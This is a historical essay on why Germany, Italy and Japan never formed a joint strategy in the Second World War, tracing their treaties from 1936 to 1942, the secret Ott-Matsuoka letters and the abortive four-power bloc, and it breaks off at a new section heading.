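# The Absence of Joint Strategy among Germany, Japan and Italy in the Second World War

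## The three allies and what a joint strategy would have required

Germany, Italy and Japan were the three main Axis powers. In the Tripartite Pact of 27 September 1940, they promised to help one another if a power not yet in the war attacked one of them, but they never made a common war plan. Italy invaded Greece in October 1940 without first settling the matter with Germany. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 without showing Japan its plans, and Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor that December without telling either ally where or when.

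In *German Strategy in the Tripartite Pact during the Second World War*, the historian Dülffer writes that Germany and Japan fought their wars "basically separately". From the early 1930s, British officials had worried that Germany, Japan and Italy would expand according to a common plan. Dülffer thinks that a coordinated challenge to the rest of the world would have had a chance.

### What each of them wanted

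In *Mein Kampf*, published in 1925, Adolf Hitler set out an empire for German settlers in eastern Europe, at the expense of Poland and Russia. He still held this aim fourteen years later. According to minutes by Galeazzo Ciano, the Italian foreign minister, cited in Paoletti's *The Last Days of Peace from within the Axis* (2019), Hitler told him on 13 August 1939 that the coming attack on Poland showed the direction in which the German people would march. By the summer of 1940 Germany had beaten France, and Britain would not make peace. On 31 July Hitler told the heads of his armed forces that Germany must eliminate Russia in the spring of 1941, although Tajima, in *Tripartite Pact between Japan, Germany and Italy*, doubts that this decision was final.

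Benito Mussolini, Italy's dictator, wanted control of the Mediterranean and a larger empire in North and East Africa. Britain and France stood in the way of both aims, so he could achieve them only by going to war with those countries, and only with Germany as an ally. Italy was short of nearly everything it needed for a big war. By 1939 it had conquered Ethiopia, fought for three years in the Spanish Civil War and occupied Albania. Paoletti describes armed forces with decent equipment but far too little of it, and a treasury with no money to buy more.

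Japan had occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931, and had been fighting the Chinese government since July 1937. The German victories of 1940 gave Japan's leaders a second aim, expansion into Southeast Asia, where France and the Netherlands could no longer defend their colonies. Tajima describes growing momentum in Japan to move into French Indochina and the Dutch East Indies. In August 1940 the Japanese foreign minister proclaimed a "Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere", a bloc of Asian countries under Japanese leadership.

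Outside the Balkans, where German and Italian interests met, the three powers wanted almost none of the same land. They could therefore fairly easily sign treaties recognising one another's claims, but this did not give them a common enemy. Hitler wanted an empire in Soviet territory, Mussolini wanted one in British and French territory, and Japan's leaders faced a Soviet army to the north and the British and American navies to the south.

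### The road to alliance, 1936 to 1939

The first treaty was the Anti-Comintern Pact, which Germany and Japan signed on 25 November 1936. The Comintern, or Communist International, was the organisation through which Moscow directed communist parties abroad. The signatories promise in the public text, reproduced in ibiblio's *Some Documents Relevant to the Alliance of Germany, Japan, and Italy*, to keep each other informed about the Comintern and to confer on defence against it, but the text does not mention armies. Italy joined the public part of the pact on 6 November 1937.

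Germany and Japan also agreed in secret that if the Soviet Union attacked or threatened one of them without provocation, the other would do nothing to relieve the Soviet Union. They also promised not to make any political treaty with the Soviet Union that went against the spirit of the agreement unless both consented. This second promise, which Gusso quotes in full in *Le tre potenze totalitarie, a ranghi sparsi, verso la guerra*, was the one that mattered in 1939.

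The German military had advised against an alliance with Japan. In May 1936, according to Tajima's *Japanese-German and Sino-German Military Cooperation in the 1930s*, the War Ministry asked the services to assess Japan's value as a military power. The navy answered that Britain and the United States, acting together in a long war, would defeat Japan by blockading its sea lanes. The army's general staff thought a Japanese-Soviet war would not decisively weaken the Soviet Union in Europe and would probably drag Japan's European allies into a serious conflict with Britain and the United States. Hitler was more hopeful. That June he told his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, that Japan would "thrash" the Soviets, according to the National WWII Museum's *Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan, and the Anti-Comintern Pact*.

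In the summer of 1938 the three governments began negotiating a military alliance, but they spent most of a year disagreeing over whom it should be against. The German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, wanted it to hold back Britain and France while Germany took Czechoslovakia. He also wanted it to frighten the United States into staying neutral, and in March 1939 he told the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, Hiroshi Oshima, that Germany and Italy expected Japan above all to help keep the Americans out. In Tokyo the army, the navy and the foreign ministry were willing to consider Britain as an opponent alongside the Soviet Union, but all three ruled out the United States. In November 1938 Japan's foreign minister, Hachiro Arita, narrowed the offer further. The treaty would be aimed at the Soviet Union, and would cover Britain or France only if they joined the Soviet side.

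By April 1939 the two sides had nearly identical drafts but still did not agree. The Japanese government accepted a treaty covering any attacker, but asked for permission to tell the British, French and American ambassadors afterwards that the treaty was aimed only at Russia. Ribbentrop and Ciano refused because such a statement would have contradicted the treaty and made it useless as a threat.

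The Japanese ambassadors then made things worse. Oshima and his colleague in Rome, Toshio Shiratori, badly wanted the alliance. Gusso describes how they set aside their instructions and assured Ribbentrop and Ciano that Japan would join in a war against Britain or France. Arita wanted them to retract the assurance, the army minister defended them, and the cabinet eventually sent instructions that Arita himself admitted were baffling. On 2 May the prime minister, Kiichiro Hiranuma, sent a message saying that Japan was ready in principle to support Germany and Italy but could give them no effective military aid now or in the near future. Ribbentrop had thus received one promise from the ambassadors and a much weaker one from their government, and it would have been hard to base a war plan on either.

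### The Pact of Steel and Italy's refusal to fight

Germany and Italy went ahead without Japan and signed the Pact of Steel on 22 May 1939. On paper it was a very strong alliance. If either country became involved in a war, even one it had started, the other had to support it at once with all its forces. They also had to consult each other whenever events threatened their common interests, and neither could make peace alone.

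The Italians signed the Pact of Steel believing that the war was years away. Ribbentrop had told Mussolini in October 1938 that it would come within three or four years, and in April 1939 General Wilhelm Keitel, chief of the German High Command, gave his Italian counterpart much the same estimate. Italy planned its rearmament on that timetable and expected its fleet to be fully operational in the summer of 1941. *Mussolini-Hitler Alliance/"Steel Pact"*, a page from nsdoku, Munich's documentation centre on Nazism, records that Mussolini reminded Hitler eight days after the signing that Italy was not yet ready.

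On 11 August, Ribbentrop told Ciano that war over Poland was close and that Germany was negotiating with Moscow. No German had told the Italian government about those talks before. Ciano is not the most reliable witness, and Paoletti warns that he rearranged his diary before his death. But Hitler's letter to Mussolini of 25 August, which ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents* includes, supports Ciano's account on the main point. Hitler wrote, "I have not kept you informed in detail," and explained that he had not known whether the talks would succeed.

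The Italians were partly to blame. Their ambassador in Berlin, Bernardo Attolico, had been reporting German preparations since April, and in July he pressed for Mussolini and Hitler to meet before Hitler made up his mind. The government in Rome wanted to postpone the meeting until September, partly because of the heat.

Mussolini answered Hitler's letter the same day. He wrote that at their meetings they had envisaged the war "for after 1942". He added that if Britain and France came in, Italy could not fight at once unless Germany immediately delivered the military supplies and raw materials Italy lacked. Dülffer calls these demands unrealistic, and Germany did not meet them. On 1 September Germany invaded Poland, and Mussolini's ministers announced that Italy would take no part. Time's *Italy* reported that month that Mussolini then had every Italian newspaper print a telegram in which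 Hitler excused him. Italy stayed out until June 1940, when France was nearly beaten.

### Nomonhan and the pact with Stalin

Japan's surprise was worse, because its soldiers were fighting the Soviet Union at the time. Since May 1939 the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria, had been fighting Soviet troops near Nomonhan, on the border with Mongolia. The Soviets opened a large offensive on 20 August. On 23 August, with the battle still going on, Ribbentrop signed a non-aggression pact in Moscow. Japan lost more than 8,600 dead and 9,000 wounded, according to the National WWII Museum's *A Shared Enmity*.

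The new treaty barred Germany from joining any group of powers directed against the Soviet Union, and an alliance of that kind was precisely what the Japanese government had spent a year asking for. Hitler explained himself in the same letter to Mussolini. Japan would probably have agreed to an alliance against Russia, he wrote, but that was of "only a secondary interest" to Germany; he needed a commitment against England, and Japan would not give one. Dülffer adds that Hitler expected Stalin to be far better than distant Japan at deterring Britain and France from fighting for Poland. (He was wrong about the deterrence, as both declared war on 3 September.)

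The Japanese foreign minister broke off the alliance talks and told the German ambassador that the pact violated the secret agreement of 1936. He also ordered Oshima to protest in Berlin. Oshima had worked for years to bring the two countries together. He held the note back until 18 September and then delivered it unofficially, according to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Japanese-German-Italian Collaboration*, a paper from the records of the Tokyo war crimes trial. Hiranuma's cabinet resigned within days of the pact. In *The Chargé in Japan (Dooman) to the Secretary of State*, the American chargé d'affaires in Tokyo reported that the newspapers did not blame the prime minister for failing to foresee "Germany's betrayal of Japan".

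On 15 September Japan agreed to a cease-fire with the Soviet Union. According to the National WWII Museum, Japanese leaders took from that summer the lasting lesson that they should deal with Stalin through diplomacy and avoid war with his army.

It is harder to say how much trust the German-Soviet pact destroyed. Germany had broken a written promise, and Japanese leaders now knew that Hitler would secretly come to terms with their enemy if it suited him. Yet some of them saw an opportunity. On 27 August the commander of the Kwantung Army proposed to attack at Nomonhan, have Germany and Italy induce the Soviets to ask for an armistice, and then bring all four powers into an alliance against Britain. In July a memorandum from Japanese foreign ministry circles had already suggested a four-power bloc and a top secret meeting of the general staffs. Japan still signed the Tripartite Pact thirteen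 months after the German-Soviet pact, but the breach had given its government a good reason not to stake a war on German promises.

### The five working parts

A joint strategy is a plan in which allies agree on their common aims, the order in which they will defeat their enemies, and who will commit which forces where. A treaty of alliance only obliges them to fight in certain cases and doesn't specify how. To move from a treaty to a joint strategy, allies need five things.

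1. An agreed order of enemies. Troops and ships sent against one enemy are missing against another, so the allies have to decide whom to beat first and whom merely to hold off in the meantime. The talks of 1938-39 failed at this point, before anyone had got as far as discussing operations.
2. Exchange of plans. Each ally has to know what the others will attack, and roughly when, early enough to change its own preparations. Sharing intelligence about an enemy is a smaller step, and the German and Japanese armies agreed to do it for Soviet forces in the autumn of 1938. Sharing a plan costs more, because it can leak and because the partner may object to it.
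3. A body that settles competing claims. Allies will disagree about where scarce forces should go, and somebody has to be able to decide. Britain and the United States gave this work to the Combined Chiefs of Staff, a standing committee of their service chiefs. The Pact of Steel provided for standing commissions too, but under the two foreign ministers, who commanded no troops.
4. Command in a shared theatre. A theatre is a large region of war treated as one area for command and planning. Where two allied armies fight side by side in one, they need a single commander, or at least a firm rule about whose orders count, or one may advance while the other digs in.
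5. Allocation of shipping, materials and technology. One ally usually has what another lacks, whether oil, rubber, cargo ships or a radar design, and handing it over weakens the giver's own forces for a while. Mussolini's request of 25 August 1939 was an early test of this, and Germany left it unmet.

The three powers needed the five items to different degrees. Germany and Italy bordered each other and would fight in the same deserts and mountains, so every item on the list mattered in practice for them. Germany and Japan were separated by the Soviet Union on land and by the British and, later, American navies at sea, so they had little use for a common commander. Allies that far apart can still attack the same enemy at the same time to make it divide its forces, and the first two items matter most for doing this.

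### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 November 1936 | Germany and Japan sign the Anti-Comintern Pact. Italy joins on 6 November 1937. |
| 22 May 1939 | Germany and Italy sign the Pact of Steel. |
| 23 August 1939 | Germany and the Soviet Union sign their non-aggression pact while Japan is fighting at Nomonhan. |
| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland. Italy stays out of the war until 10 June 1940. |
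| 27 September 1940 | Germany, Italy and Japan sign the Tripartite Pact. |
| 28 October 1940 | Italy invades Greece. |
| 13 April 1941 | Japan and the Soviet Union sign a neutrality pact, each promising to stay neutral if another power attacks the other. |
| 22 June 1941 | Germany invades the Soviet Union under the code name Barbarossa. |
| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor. Germany and Italy declare war on the United States on 11 December. |
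| 18 January 1942 | The three powers sign a military agreement that divides the world into two zones of operations at 70 degrees east. |
| 8 September 1943 | Italy announces its armistice with the Allies. |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany's surrender takes effect. Italy declares war on Japan in July, and Japan signs its surrender on 2 September. |

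## What the treaties promised and what they left out

After the breach of August 1939, Germany, Italy and Japan signed three more agreements that could have given them a joint strategy. They promised to help each other in the Tripartite Pact of September 1940, ruled out a separate peace in the agreement of 11 December 1941, and divided most of the world into zones of operations in the military agreement of 18 January 1942. Only the last dealt with how to fight, and its main effect was to keep the partners' operations separate.

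### The Tripartite Pact

Germany's victory over France in June 1940 revived the alliance talks. From 9 September, Japan's new foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, negotiated in Tokyo with the German ambassador, General Eugen Ott, and Ribbentrop's special envoy, Heinrich Stahmer. They finished in under three weeks. In a postwar statement printed in *Mitteilungen des Österreichischen Staatsarchivs* (1968), a Japanese minister recalled that a committee of the Privy Council, the emperor's advisory body, began examining the treaty at ten in the morning on 26 September. The full council met that evening, and the three governments signed the treaty in Berlin the next day.

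According to Dülffer, Germany wanted the Tripartite Pact to deter the United States from going deeper into the war on Britain's side, while Japan mainly hoped it would improve relations with the Soviet Union. Japan also wanted to keep open the possibility of talks with the Americans.

The treaty has only six articles, which ibiblio's *Tripartite Pact* (1940) gives in full. In the first two, Japan recognised German and Italian leadership in a "new order in Europe", and Germany and Italy recognised Japanese leadership in Greater East Asia. The signatories drew no boundary around either region. They did not mention India or the Middle East, which lay between the two regions and caused trouble in 1942.

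In Article III of the Tripartite Pact, Germany, Italy and Japan promised to help one another "with all political, economic and military means" if a power not yet involved in the European war or in Japan's war with China attacked one of them. This left two large gaps. The promise did not cover a war between Britain and Japan, because Britain was already fighting Germany and Italy. It also did not cover new wars that a signatory started, so the pact did not require Japan to help Germany after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, or Germany to help Japan after Pearl Harbor. The Pact of Steel between Germany and Italy had gone much further, since it covered wars that one of the partners had begun.

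The governments agreed in Article IV to set up joint technical commissions "without delay". Article V stated that the treaty would not affect the existing political status between each signatory and the Soviet Union. Ott testified after the war that this article was Ribbentrop's idea. With the Soviet Union excluded, Article III could apply to only one great power, the United States. Article VI set the treaty's term at ten years.

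The pact does not rank the signatories' enemies or list any forces, and none of the signatories promised to tell the others its plans. These omissions may not have seemed a defect at the time, because a treaty meant to frighten the Americans needed only to sound strong. Matsuoka told his colleagues, according to the same postwar statement, that "a firm stand on our part is the only way war can be prevented". But most Americans took the pact as a provocation, Dülffer writes, and their government sped up its aid to Britain and its own preparations for war.

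The Japanese navy was the ministry with most to lose, because it would have to do the fighting against the United States and knew that it was not ready. Two admirals who had served in Tokyo in 1940 explained its consent in interviews that appear in ibiblio's *Circumstances which led the Japanese Navy to agree to the Tripartite Pact* (1953). Admiral Takata recalled that the navy minister, Zengo Yoshida, broke down under the strain and went into hospital, and that a new minister took over on 5 September. Some officers were prepared to accept the alliance so long as it did not automatically take Japan into a German-American war. Admiral Kondo, then deputy chief of the naval staff, added that the navy feared an open conflict with the army if it went on refusing. He also said it had to respect the opinion of a foreign minister who insisted that the alliance would prevent war. (These are memories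 from thirteen years later, of men with a lost war to explain.)

### The Ott-Matsuoka letters

"Not automatically" was hard to reconcile with Article III, and Matsuoka dealt with the difficulty in secret. Menzel (1957) pieced the story together in *Der geheime deutsch-japanische Notenaustausch zum Dreimächtepakt*, mainly from a small confidential book that Shunichi Matsumoto, head of the treaty section in the Japanese foreign ministry, compiled for officials in October 1940.

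On 19 September Matsuoka put Japan's extra wishes into a secret protocol and two notes. They reached Ribbentrop in Rome the next day, and he told Mussolini that he found them "somewhat childish". Mussolini replied that the Japanese were rather clever children. Ott and Stahmer objected that the papers were one-sided. The Japanese then recast them as an exchange of letters between the two countries, but on 24 September Berlin rejected those too. That evening Ott, Stahmer and Matsuoka agreed on the wording anyway. On 27 September, while the ministers were signing the pact in Berlin, Ott and Matsuoka exchanged six letters in Tokyo.

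Three of the six mattered most, and the others mainly confirmed or acknowledged them.

- In the first, Ott wrote that the three powers must decide in joint consultation whether an attack in the sense of Article III had taken place. He also promised German mediation with Moscow, industrial and technical help as far as possible, and full support if a new power attacked Japan.
- In another, Matsuoka warned that war between Japan and Britain was possible and said he was confident that Germany would do its utmost to help. He had originally asked for a clear promise. Ott repeated the letter back to him and took note of it, which committed Germany to very little.
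- A third letter concerned Germany's former colonies in the Pacific. Japan would keep the islands it already administered, in return for some compensation. (Matsumoto recorded that the negotiators mentioned six sacks of coffee.) The other colonies would return to Germany at the peace, and Germany would then discuss passing them on. Ott later testified that, as Matsuoka presented it, this concession was what won over the Japanese navy.

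The first letter required a joint decision on whether an attack had taken place, but there was no provision for two partners to outvote the third. Japan could therefore refuse to recognise an attack on Germany and stay out. Matsuoka and the navy minister used this to calm doubters in the naval staff and the Privy Council. Menzel reads the letter as giving Japan the right to interpret its own obligation, which goes slightly further than the wording.

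Ott ended the letter by stating that its views were Ribbentrop's own and matched the instructions he had repeatedly received. Neither claim was true of the letters as a whole, which Berlin had just rejected. Under interrogation in 1946, Ott claimed that he had had no time to ask for permission. Matsumoto's account, written within weeks of the events and before anyone faced a court, contradicts him and says that Berlin refused twice. Menzel's explanation for Ott's conduct is that Matsuoka must have made it clear that the treaty would fail without the letters.

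Ribbentrop probably never learned of them. Ott left it to Stahmer to tell him, and Stahmer seems not to have. In March 1941 the two most senior officials in the German foreign ministry wrote memoranda about the Pacific colonies without knowing that a letter on the subject existed. The Soviet government had asked about secret protocols, and on 2 October 1940 Ribbentrop (1940) authorised his representative in Moscow to tell the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, "most emphatically" that there were none, which he may well have believed.

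The two governments therefore understood the alliance differently from the first day. The Germans thought the treaty would bring Japan in if the United States attacked, while the Japanese had a document under which they would have to agree first. In practice, the letters were never needed. In November 1941 Shigenori Togo, by then foreign minister, cited Ott's promise of support when he instructed Oshima to bring Germany into a war against the United States, but Ribbentrop was already willing and Oshima did not have to mention it. The misunderstanding would have done damage if the Americans had attacked Germany first, for instance in the Atlantic. Ribbentrop might then have been counting on the Japanese fleet while the Japanese government thought it was free to wait.

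Italy had no part in the exchange. Germany and Japan both doubted that the Italians could keep a secret.

### The commissions

Article IV had called for commissions without delay, but the governments took almost three months to agree on them. UBC's *Memorandum*, a document from the Tokyo war crimes trial, contains the agreement that Ott, Matsuoka and the Italian ambassador signed on 20 December 1940. Tokyo, Berlin and Rome would each have a general, a military and an economic commission. The host country's foreign minister chaired the general commission, and the ambassadors of the other two countries were members. In Tokyo, Japanese army and navy officers made up the military commission with the German and Italian service attachés. Berlin and Rome followed the same pattern.

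None of these bodies could decide anything. A military commission submitted its proposals to the general commission, which submitted them to the three governments for final approval. The military and economic commissions had no fixed timetable and were to meet when the general commission invited them or when "the necessity arises". The attachés who sat on them could pass on information, but they had no forces to assign and no authority to settle disputes over forces.

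Some senior people sat on the commissions. The Japanese members at various times included Matsuoka, Togo and Oshima, according to the prosecutors' opening statement at the Tokyo trial, in University of Virginia Law Library's *Collaboration Between Japan, Germany and Italy, Volume 1*. In Berlin, Vice Admiral Nomura headed the Japanese side of the military commission and Admiral Groos represented Germany. But Hitler had early on restricted the military commissions to matters that concerned all three powers equally, chiefly economic warfare, in his order on collaboration with Japan, which PHDN (1945) quotes from the Nuremberg trial.

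Economic warfare was also the first item in a draft work programme for the Berlin economic commission, dated 28 April 1941, in the University of Virginia Law Library's *Collaboration between Japan, Germany and Italy Vol. VI*. According to a summary held by the library, the officials who drafted the programme wanted to exchange information about neutral countries, buy up goods there to disturb the markets, deprive the enemy of shipping and pass patents to one another. They also limited the commission to giving advice. Once the main commission and the governments had approved a proposal, the governments would negotiate over it directly, which they could have done without a commission.

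It is hard to establish how often the commissions met. The Berlin commission certainly met on 15 December 1941, when Ribbentrop chaired and Oshima and the Italian ambassador, Dino Alfieri, attended. The official report, carried in the Otago Daily Times' *Axis Pact Signatories* (1941), said that the partners had laid down plans for their common tasks "in detail", but it named none of them. In January 1947 Togo's lawyer, Major Blakeney, told the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (1947) that nothing in evidence showed that the commission had ever met or functioned. Japan had named Togo to the commissions only in February 1942, and Blakeney was wrong if he meant the Berlin one. Still, the prosecutors were trying to prove a three-power conspiracy and had captured files to draw on, so an important decision by a commission would have helped them a great deal. Dülffer judges that the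 commissions never gained much importance.

### No separate peace

In late November 1941 the Japanese government, expecting war with the United States, asked Germany to join the war and sign a treaty ruling out a separate peace, as Oshima told his interrogators in a transcript at the University of Virginia Law Library. Germany agreed to both on 11 December. In Article I of the new agreement, which is in the library's *Collaboration between Japan, Germany and Italy Vol. VII*, the three governments undertook to fight the United States and the British Empire by all means until victory. In Article II they promised not to conclude an armistice or peace with either enemy "without complete understanding between themselves".

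The agreement went beyond the Tripartite Pact in one important respect, because for the first time all three powers were at war with the same two enemies and had said so in a treaty. But it left out the Soviet Union, which was fighting most of the German army and had a neutrality pact with Japan. Germany could still make peace with Moscow, and Japan could still stay out of that war. The agreement also contained no plan for defeating Britain and the United States. Blakeney reasonably called agreements of this type "routine among allies" once a war has started. A promise to go on fighting can at most keep a partner from leaving, and this one failed to do so in September 1943, when the Italian government that had replaced Mussolini's made its own armistice.

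### The military agreement of January 1942

The idea of a military agreement came from Tokyo. *Die „Militärische Vereinbarung zwischen Deutschland, Italien und Japan“ vom 18. Januar 1942* (Martin, 1967) traces it to a conference before the emperor on 6 September 1941, where General Sugiyama, chief of the Japanese army staff, asked for military arrangements with Germany in case Japan went to war. By 15 November Japanese leaders were discussing a plan for a coalition war. They considered linking up by sea between Suez and the Indian Ocean, and breaking American will by defeating Britain first. This was a real strategic idea that set an order of enemies, and it did not yet divide the war into separate zones.

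The line appeared in the draft that Oshima handed to Ribbentrop on 15 December, after the session of the commissions. It followed the 70th meridian east, which crosses western Siberia and reaches the Indian Ocean near the mouth of the Indus. By then Japan was winning everywhere. Martin thinks its leaders wanted a treaty to secure the empire they were about to conquer, and that the navy probably also wanted to tie the army to the Pacific war. Much of the army favoured joining Germany against the Soviet Union, and a fixed line across Asia would make such a campaign harder to arrange.

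The final text, which is in the same trial volume at the University of Virginia Law Library, differed little from this draft. The table below sorts the final text's clauses by whether they separated or joined the partners' operations.

| Clause | Provision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| I.1 | Japan operates east of about 70° east, on land and at sea, as far as the west coast of America | Separates |
| I.2 | Germany and Italy operate west of the line, as far as the east coast of America | Separates |
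| I.3 | In the Indian Ocean either side may cross the line "according to the situation" | Joins, by permission |
| II.1a-b | Japan destroys enemy bases in Greater East Asia and seeks control of the western Pacific | Separates |
| II.2a-b | Germany and Italy destroy enemy bases in the Near and Middle East, the Mediterranean and the Atlantic, and attack enemy trade | Separates |
| II.1c, II.2c | If the British and American fleets concentrate largely in one ocean, the partner from the other ocean sends part of its navy there | Joins, on a condition |
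| III.1 | The partners keep in contact about important points of operational planning | Joins, without details |
| III.2 | They cooperate in economic warfare and give notice before carrying it into another's zone | Joins |
| III.3-5 | They exchange intelligence, cooperate in psychological warfare and secure military communications | Joins |
| III.6 | They work towards air links, where technically possible, and open sea routes across the Indian Ocean | Joins |

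Most of the clauses provided for cooperation, and some of them were sensible. The one on the fleets dealt with a real danger. If Britain and the United States sent most of their ships against Japan, for example, the German and Italian navies promised to send help, even though this would weaken their own forces at home. Under Clause III.2, the most practical, a partner that wanted to raid shipping across the line would announce its plan beforehand and in return could expect bases, supplies, repairs and rest for its crews. Submarines in the Indian Ocean later made some use of such arrangements.

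The agreement defined the zones more precisely than the promises of cooperation. The zones had a boundary in degrees, and each partner could keep to its own side without consulting the others. The promise about the fleets gave no numbers, and the agreement created no body to judge when the enemy had concentrated "largely" in one ocean or how many ships made up "part" of a navy. "Maintenance of contact" about planning could mean anything from an exchange of war plans to a conversation between attachés. The tasks in Part II were mostly things that each partner already wanted to do, so they could sign without changing their plans. The odd exception was the conquest of bases in the Middle East, which Germany took on while its army was fighting to survive outside Moscow.

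The agreement does not mention the Soviet Union, although the line runs through Soviet territory. Soviet historians later emphasized this omission. One of them, V. L. Israelyan, whom Martin cites, argued that Japan had used the line to secure the Asian part of the Soviet Union for itself. Martin replies that Japan persistently refused to enter the war against the Soviet Union, and that the line blocked the joint operation against the Soviets that part of the Japanese army wanted. Martin's reading fits better with what Japan did afterwards. For the war as a whole, the omission is the biggest fault in the text, because it left Germany's largest campaign outside the plan, so the partners could not agree on which enemy came first.

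### How Germany came to sign it

German officers saw most of these problems before the signing. Hitler and Ribbentrop had the draft sent to Groos for a military opinion, and he circulated it to the services but forgot the operations staff of the OKW, the High Command of the German Armed Forces. Karl Ritter, the diplomat who coordinated the pact's business, had to send it a copy himself. (General Walter Warlimont, the deputy chief of that staff, later wrote that it had neither worked on the document nor seen it. Martin found its written comments in the files.)

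The German navy was the first to respond. On 17 December its chief of staff, Vice Admiral Fricke, met Nomura, who tried to reassure him that this was only a generally worded paper to lay before the emperor. The German officers didn't believe him and suspected that Japan wanted to rule half the globe, from the Indus to Hawaii, and was using a military agreement to settle a political frontier in advance. Two days later they proposed dropping the line. The partners would instead set limits in the Indian Ocean together as the situation required, and on land each would advance as far as the safety of its own "living space" demanded. The OKW's operations staff agreed.

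The army general staff under General Franz Halder also objected to the line, and asked for much more useful help. Fresh troops from Siberia had just joined the Soviet counter-offensive near Moscow, so Halder wanted the Japanese to stage military demonstrations in Manchuria that would make Stalin keep his remaining forces in the Far East. He also wanted them to cut the Allied supply routes to the Soviet Union through Vladivostok and the Persian Gulf. But he did not insist on putting these requests in the treaty, because negotiating over them would cause delay. He was content for someone to raise them orally at the signing.

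The armaments office of the OKW was concerned with coal and iron, and in a letter of 23 December it proposed moving the line far east, to the river Yenisei and then along the Soviet border with Mongolia and China. Germany would get the industrial region around Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and Japan would get Afghanistan and western India in exchange. At the time German troops had not taken Moscow, some 2,800 kilometres west of Novosibirsk. Ritter noted in the margin that the proposal was politically even worse than the 70th meridian. The office added that it might be best to have no line at all.

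Groos judged that none of this was serious enough to prevent acceptance, and that Germany could raise its doubts in later talks. Only the clause on the air link changed noticeably. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, thought flights to East Asia were impossible, so Keitel had the clause restricted. This is why the final text includes a condition about technical requirements. Hitler had no military objection and waited for his foreign minister's view.

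Ribbentrop wanted to accept. He argued that if Germany disputed the line, the Japanese would suspect it of having designs on British India, and that Germany would benefit if Japan set its aims in East Asia as wide as possible. He also dropped a letter, already drafted for Keitel, that would have given the Japanese the German objections in writing. Hitler approved on 30 or 31 December. Ribbentrop's reasoning made sense as diplomacy, since he wanted to keep Japan attacking, but Germany gave up its one chance to bargain for Halder's requests while Japan wanted a German signature.

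The Italians became involved very late. Ribbentrop and Oshima had agreed not to consult them on important questions, and the Comando Supremo, the Italian high command, received the draft only on 26 December. The Comando Supremo and the government in Rome both accepted it.

By 7 January 1942 the three sides had settled the wording, but they did not sign for another eleven days. Martin thinks the press statement was probably what held them up. The Germans wanted to announce only that an agreement existed, while the Japanese and Italians insisted on mentioning the common enemy. In the end each published its own version. The Italians named the United States and England, and the Germans spoke of guidelines for joint operations against "the common enemies". The Japanese said that the armed forces had reached complete agreement. Martin takes this to mean that Japan would not widen the war by attacking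 the Soviet Union, and he thinks the looser German wording reflected Ribbentrop's hope that it would. That is a lot to read into a few words, but the three governments clearly had trouble even naming their enemies together. (In the same weeks British and American leaders were conferring in Washington about their joint war.)

Keitel signed the agreement for Germany on 18 January. Nomura and the military attaché, General Banzai, signed for Japan, and the attaché General Marras signed for Italy. At the breakfast that followed, Keitel explained Germany's objections to the agreement to the two Japanese officers, but neither Japan nor Germany had to act on them.

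Goeschel (2022), in *Performing the New Order*, accepts that the three powers had no common military strategy but warns against treating such occasions as a charade. He argues that public displays of unity held the alliance together and made it look formidable to its own peoples and to its enemies. The handling of this agreement supports him by showing how much the display mattered to the people in charge. Ribbentrop sent the text to none of his missions abroad. Even the embassies in Tokyo and Rome received only a paraphrase, and his diplomats had orders to stress the partners' unity if anybody asked. But the wish to appear united was also a reason for leaving the German objections out of the treaty.

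## Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union: withheld plans and the 1941 neutrality pact

The military agreement of January 1942 left out the Soviet Union because Germany was at war with it and Japan was neutral. In the autumn of 1940, both governments had talked of bringing Stalin in as a fourth partner against Britain. Hitler then decided to attack the Soviet Union instead and did not tell the Japanese.

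### The four-power bloc

Ribbentrop was the main German promoter of the idea, which Dülffer describes as a continental bloc from Madrid to Yokohama that took over similar Japanese plans and had Hitler's support for a time. Under the plan, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union would all expand southwards, largely at the expense of the British Empire, and so would have no reason to fight one another. *The Russo-German Alliance* (Rossi, 1949) quotes Ribbentrop as saying at Nuremberg that he had wanted to include the Russians in the Tripartite Pact and "make it a four-power pact". If the plan had worked, the partners would have agreed on an order of enemies, with Britain first.

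Molotov came to Berlin on 12 and 13 November 1940. In their last conversation, which ibiblio reproduces from the German minutes, Ribbentrop outlined a ten-year agreement. The four powers would respect one another's spheres of influence and join no combination directed against any of them. A secret protocol would name the direction in which each would expand: Germany into Central Africa, Italy into North and Northeast Africa, Japan south of its home islands, and the Soviet Union towards the Indian Ocean. Ribbentrop also offered to mediate between Moscow and Tokyo. In return for a non-aggression pact, he said, the Japanese would recognise Soviet spheres of influence in Outer Mongolia and Xinjiang and meet Soviet wishes half-way over their oil and coal concessions on Sakhalin, the island north of Japan. (He stressed that Japan had not asked him to mediate. Ott had promised Matsuoka just this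 kind of help in the letters that Ribbentrop probably never saw.)

Molotov was more interested in Finland, Bulgaria and the Turkish Straits than in the Indian Ocean. On an evening prolonged by a British air raid, he also remarked that the Germans were assuming they had already won the war against England. On 25 November he told the German ambassador in Moscow, Count von der Schulenburg, that the Soviet Union would accept the draft on four conditions. Germany had to withdraw its troops from Finland at once. Bulgaria had to sign a mutual assistance pact with the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union had to get a base near the Straits. The other powers had to recognise the area south of Batum and Baku, towards the Persian Gulf, as the centre of Soviet aspirations. Japan had to give up its concessions in northern Sakhalin.

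Hitler never answered the Soviet conditions, and on 18 December he signed the directive to prepare Barbarossa. Dülffer regards the invasion as the stronger of two alternatives that German leaders were considering, the other being the bloc, because Hitler had wanted an eastern empire all along. That seems right, though those conditions would have been hard for any German government to accept.

Germany was slow to tell Japan that the idea had failed. Two days after the talks, Ernst von Weizsäcker, the state secretary in the German foreign ministry, told all German missions abroad that the two sides had agreed on every important question. As late as 28 March 1941, Matsuoka asked Ribbentrop whether Hitler had ever considered an alliance of Russia, Japan and Germany.

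### Order No. 24

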